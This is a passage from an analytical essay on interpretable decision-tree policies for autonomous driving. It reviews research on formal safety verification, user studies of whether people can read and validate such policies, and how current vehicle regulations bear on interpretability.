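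The check covers one decision at a time. Preventing a collision requires closed-loop safety, which means that the car and policy together never reach a dangerous state. To prove this, a verifier needs a model of how the car moves and must trace how each action affects the next decision.

In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) study whether a system controlled by a decision tree always reaches its goal without entering a forbidden region. They show that when the system has no time limit for reaching the goal, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm, however long it runs, can answer it correctly for every such system. This is true even with the simplest physics, where the action alone determines how the state changes. The numbers that describe the state can serve as a computer's memory, and the tree's tests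 and actions can carry out a program on it. An algorithm that always predicted whether the system reaches a certain state could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

With a time limit, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. It is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and all known methods can take exponential time. The work can grow this quickly because the verifier must split any set of possible states that spans several leaves and follow each piece separately. A 16-leaf tree could in principle produce 16 pieces after one step and about a trillion after ten. These results apply to trees with a fixed action in each leaf. Such trees are a special case of ICCTs, so ICCTs are no easier to verify in the worst case.

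Neither result rules out a proof for a particular tree. Schilling and colleagues built a verifier that starts with a set of states and calculates a set that contains every state the system can reach in one control period, and slightly more. It splits this set where the tree's thresholds cut through it, then repeats the process. It also covers the time between decisions, so it can detect a vehicle that leaves its lane and returns before the next reading. If all the new sets fall inside sets the verifier has already covered, the system can't reach any new states, and the proof holds indefinitely. They used this method to prove that a five-node tree keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. A preliminary attempt failed when the pole started out hanging down.

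Their largest example, a 177-node tree that flies a quadrotor along a safe corridor, took less than seven minutes to verify. Earlier researchers had verified the neural network that this tree imitates, but they had to divide the starting states into 16 parts and spend between 10 and 59 minutes on each. The two efforts used different tools, so the difference in time may not be due to the tree alone. Schilling and colleagues also point out a disadvantage of trees. The thresholds that make a single decision easy to check can make a sequence of decisions harder to check. A network usually gives similar actions in similar situations, which keeps a set of states together, whereas a tree can give very different actions on either side of a threshold. The effort of verification depends mainly on how often a set falls across a threshold.

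### How far a proof reaches

Recent work on trees that balance a pole shows what tests can miss. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, chose six tree policies with average returns of at least 490 out of 500. The return counts the steps before the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so it measures the same safety property that the verifier checks. Yet their verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. The verifier's "safe" verdicts are proofs, but it can wrongly call a tree unsafe because the sets it calculates are slightly too large. For two of the trees, however, the team found real runs that failed. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions, so a thousand test runs would almost certainly have missed the problem.

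A proof covering only the first few steps would have missed it too. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, which introduced VIPER, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) verified a pole-balancing tree for its first ten steps. All six newer trees pass that test.

König and colleagues also use failed proofs to improve the tree. Their program traces each failure back to earlier states and starts half of the further training runs there. For pole balancing, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. The verifier could not prove any tree from the 48 training runs safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. The method did better on a simpler task with two inputs, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, it produced a tree that provably gets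 the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. Extra training without the failed cases produced such a tree in 46 runs.

Pole balancing involves four numbers and known physics, whereas the ring-road policy takes 66 inputs and the drivers around it act partly at random. A closed-loop proof for the ring road would need firm limits on what those drivers can do, and would hold only as long as real drivers stayed within them. The 2023 and 2026 verifiers are also designed for trees in which each leaf gives one fixed action. They would suit an ICCT with fixed numbers in its leaves, but would have to be extended to handle the linear formulas of a 2-feature ICCT.

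Paleja's group has taken the less demanding approach of predicting crashes during a run. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, Hirota, Sane and Paleja use trees that plan ten actions at a time. A program feeds the planned actions into a model of the environment and checks for a crash. They tested this on the harder version of Lunar Lander, which has wind and engine noise, but not on a driving task. Of 100 runs, 96 produced a prediction.

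| What happened | Predicted success | Predicted crash |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 50 | 29 |
| Crash | 2 | 15 |

The predictions were right in 65 of the 96 runs, or 68%. Always predicting success would have been right in 79 runs but would have missed all 17 crashes. The method is valuable because it missed only 2 of them, and it predicted crashes about seven steps ahead. It also raised 29 false alarms, so about two in three of its crash warnings were wrong. With only 17 crashes, the miss rate is uncertain and could plausibly be as high as one in three.

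Hirota and colleagues call this "temporal robustness verification", but it is a forecast. The program follows a planned sequence of actions from one starting state, and wind or noise may push the lander somewhere else. A proof would have to cover every disturbance within stated limits. A run verified as safe could then crash only if the model was wrong, whereas this method missed two crashes. Such a forecast could still be useful in a car as a warning to slow down or hand over control, if false alarms are rare enough that people keep paying attention.

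## Whether people can check a tree, and the case for using one on the road

Paleja and Gombolay want people, as well as computers, to be able to check a driving policy before a car uses it. They argue that an explanation added to a neural network after training may be wrong about what the network does. They add that the people responsible for a car's safety need to see its whole policy, and that readable trees drive about as well as networks. They conclude that safety-critical driving should use readable policies.

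In 2022 Paleja and colleagues called such models "necessary for the deployment of autonomous vehicles". They said developers, insurance companies, law enforcement and passengers would gain from seeing how a car reaches its decisions. Paleja has kept to this view. In the abstract of *Personalized and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Positive Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2023 talk at Temple University, Paleja describes the goal as "transparent systems that can support users". *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, from October 2026, opens by claiming that fields such as healthcare and autonomous transport "cannot afford delegating final decision-making" to black-box models, and it warns that explanations of those models give a "false sense of security".

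Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black-box models instead of building interpretable ones from the start "is likely to perpetuate bad practices" and could do catastrophic harm. Rudin's examples include criminal justice and healthcare. The ICCT papers apply the argument to cars, where an explanation may be right about one situation and wrong about the next.

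Suppose a network brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead is shorter than the distance its own car covers in two seconds. An explanation based on the network's behaviour at around 10 m/s might be that it brakes when the gap falls below 20 metres. But at 20 m/s, the network brakes when the gap falls below 40 metres. Anyone who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect the car to keep its speed at 20 m/s with a 30-metre gap.

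The branch a person reads in a tree is the calculation that produces the action, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong. This also holds for a tree distilled from a network, as long as the tree controls the car. Paleja and colleagues object that a distilled tree only approximates the network. That matters if people use the tree to explain the network. If the tree replaces the network, however, a poor approximation makes the car drive worse but doesn't make the tree harder to read. Rudin's argument supports readable policies however engineers obtain them.

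### What 34 people did with a tree and a network

For their 2023 paper, Paleja and colleagues asked 34 people, with an average age of 25, to work out by hand what a driving policy would do. In an online survey, each person saw an ICCT drawn as a tree, an ICCT written as text, and a neural network. The text version had a short paragraph for each leaf, with the conditions that lead to it followed by its formula. Three times for each model, participants received a set of inputs and had to calculate the action. Each action consisted of an acceleration and a lane change, so the highest possible score was six per model.

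On the I-94 highway task, participants calculated the tree's output correctly more often than the network's (p < 0.05, so chance would produce such a difference less than one time in 20). They were also faster with the tree and the text than with the network, and rated both more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001 for each). The tree and the text did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Results for the multi-lane ring road followed the same pattern.

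Participants did not improve with practice, and were most accurate and fastest on the first of their three attempts. The authors attribute this to fatigue or to easier first questions, since fewer cars are on the road early in a run. Also showing some participants a picture of the traffic did not improve their scores or ratings. But each person saw only one of the two roads, either with the picture or without it. If the groups were equal in size, the I-94 comparison had eight or nine people on each side, too few to rule out a benefit.

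In the study, people could follow a tree by hand and found it easier than following a network. This main result is believable but unsurprising, because a person has to use only one branch of a tree but nearly all of a network's weights.

The paper also describes the trees as "quicker to validate", which goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment timed how long participants took to calculate an output, and none of them had to look for a fault. Validating a policy means judging whether it does the right thing, and a participant could correctly work out that the car will accelerate at 2 m/s² without noticing that someone is standing in front of it.

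### Finding faults in readable models

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Paleja worked after earning a doctorate, have tested people on this harder task. They used signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for rules about what a robot must do and when. For example, a rule might require a robot to reach a flag within 30 steps and always stay clear of its opponents.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people 30 cases each from a simple game of capture the flag. Each case had a map and a set of rules for the robots on one team. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether the rules allowed the team to lose, or whether they were impossible to satisfy. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give about 33%.

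The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference. Participants usually recognised valid rules, but when the rules allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The thirteen participants who said they were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) scored somewhat better than the rest, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

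Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret rules in temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone except its authors. The ICCT team did better than that by running a user study at all.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) followed up in *STL*, trying to improve people's performance by making them work through examples. They gave 55 people ten cases each from a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, "valid" or "invalid". One group just answered. A second had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". A third did the same, but a program also told them whether each route obeyed the rules.

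| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. The figures leave out eight people who gave up. Drawing routes nearly doubled the time people took without clearly improving their answers, and 34% of the routes people drew without feedback broke the rules they were meant to follow. Hurley and colleagues write that accuracy of 60 to 70% would be unacceptable for most real uses of automation. They compare calling a method interpretable without evidence to calling it accurate without measuring its accuracy.

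These results apply only partly to ICCTs. A temporal-logic rule describes a whole route, whereas a decision node in an ICCT tests a simpler condition, such as whether the speed is above 3 m/s. But anyone validating an ICCT must still consider every situation it might encounter and predict where each action will take the car. In the example from the discussion of closed-loop safety, the two-leaf tree drove into a standing person even though each of its decisions looked reasonable on its own.

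A third set of experiments tested linear formulas, the kind of model an ICCT uses in its leaves. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw a formula with two inputs, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw a formula with eight inputs, and others saw only the model's prediction. For ordinary apartments, the predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

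As in the ICCT study, people who saw the short formula were best at predicting the model's output. They did not follow the model's advice more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs, although following it would have improved their estimates. The researchers also included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

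The disadvantage did not appear in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, but not for participants who read a message saying the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd number of bathrooms because the numbers in the formula took up their attention. If so, a car's software could fix the problem by flagging unusual situations to the person checking it.

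The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, and an engineer who spends a week with a driving policy may do much better. The researchers' own experience suggests this, because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the apartments it mispriced. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. A developer could search an ICCT for weaknesses in the same way, which seems a better argument for readable policies than the lay participants' results.

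### Seeing a policy and being able to change it

Paleja's thesis describes an experiment in which fifty people played Overcooked, a video game where two cooks prepare soup, with an AI as the second cook. They played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In four of the five groups, the AI used a discrete type of tree that Gombolay's group developed from the ICCT. One group saw the tree between rounds, while another played with the same tree but never saw it.

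Seeing the tree did not directly improve scores, but participants who saw it viewed their partner more positively. A third group could edit the tree between rounds. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, this group scored significantly higher than the group that could only look at the tree. The evidence is limited because each group had ten people, but it suggests that a readable policy helps most when people can act on what they read. Paleja adds that some participants found the trees hard to interpret.

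The fifth group played with a neural network and did best overall. The network was also stronger than the tree when playing with simulated partners, scoring 403 to the tree's 315 in the first kitchen and 295 to 171 in the second. So the claim that readable policies perform as well as networks largely holds in the simulated driving tasks but not in this game. Paleja reaches the same conclusion and calls for readable policies that can compete with black-box models from the start.

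### Limits on readability

Paleja and colleagues concede that passengers may not understand an output such as a steering angle, and that software may have to translate it into something more meaningful. That would bring back explanations added after the fact, though simple ones that engineers could easily check. The researchers also acknowledge that harder tasks may need trees too large for ordinary users to follow, but they expect that experts could still verify these trees and read them one part at a time.

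Another difficulty, in their view, is that nobody knows exactly how a tree's depth and the number of inputs in its formulas affect how well people understand it. The user study compared trees with text and networks but did not compare trees of different sizes, so it doesn't show how large a tree can get before people can no longer read it.

In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026), Hirota, Sane and Paleja accept that reviewing a very large tree takes a long time and may be confusing. But planning ten actions at a time makes their trees much larger, because every extra action needs its own formula in every leaf. On the harder version of Lunar Lander, trees trained from scratch averaged about 75 parameters with one action and between 440 and 506 with ten. An engineer therefore has about six times as many numbers to check, though a passenger may find the plan easier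 to follow.

A tree is also only as readable as its inputs. A person can understand a test such as "is the gap in the left lane under 12 metres?" because the simulator supplies the gap. In the I-280 simulation, the policy also receives the target lane that leads to the next stretch of its route, so another program has already made part of the driving decision.

On a real road, such quantities usually come from neural networks trained to recognise objects. If the network misses a cyclist, the tree receives a long gap and accelerates as designed. An investigator could read the branch, see that the gap was wrong and conclude that the decision rule was not at fault. That is useful, but the tree would not make it easier to find out why the network missed the cyclist.

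### What the rules for driverless cars ask for

According to the ICCT papers, a lack of interpretability limits the use of neural networks in a field as heavily regulated as driving. Existing rules give this claim little support. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the test is whether a vehicle can travel autonomously "safely and legally". The Act also requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents with driving tests, and requires the car to record events such as a request for the driver to take over.

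As of 2025, the United States had no federal approval process for driverless cars. Manufacturers certified their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and a 2021 order from the national road-safety regulator required companies to report crashes. None of these rules required a driving policy that a person could read in full.

Companies have also deployed driverless cars without readable policies, so the claim that deployment requires interpretable policies is false if taken literally. Waymo, the US robotaxi operator, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, with neural networks in central parts of its system. It argues that its cars are safe by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and by comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers. Passengers in such cars often see the planned path on a screen, as Hirota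 and colleagues note, but a neural network can supply that path as well as a tree can.

The authors could answer that they are describing what regulators ought to require. Crash rates show how often cars crash on the roads where they have driven, but not why one of them turned into a cyclist's path, or whether the cars have a rare fault that hasn't shown up yet. After a crash, an investigator with the recorded inputs and the ICCT could find the exact tests and formula that produced the car's action. With a network, the investigator could replay the recording and change the inputs one at a time to see which of them mattered, but would have to infer the reason from many such trials.

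This is a good reason to prefer a tree that drives as well as a network. It is a weaker reason to replace a network that has a strong safety record. A regulator would first need evidence that the tree is at least as safe on real roads, and ICCTs have only driven in simulators and on small laboratory robots. A readable decision rule would also help less if most serious errors come from misjudging the car's surroundings, because the rule would rarely reveal the cause.
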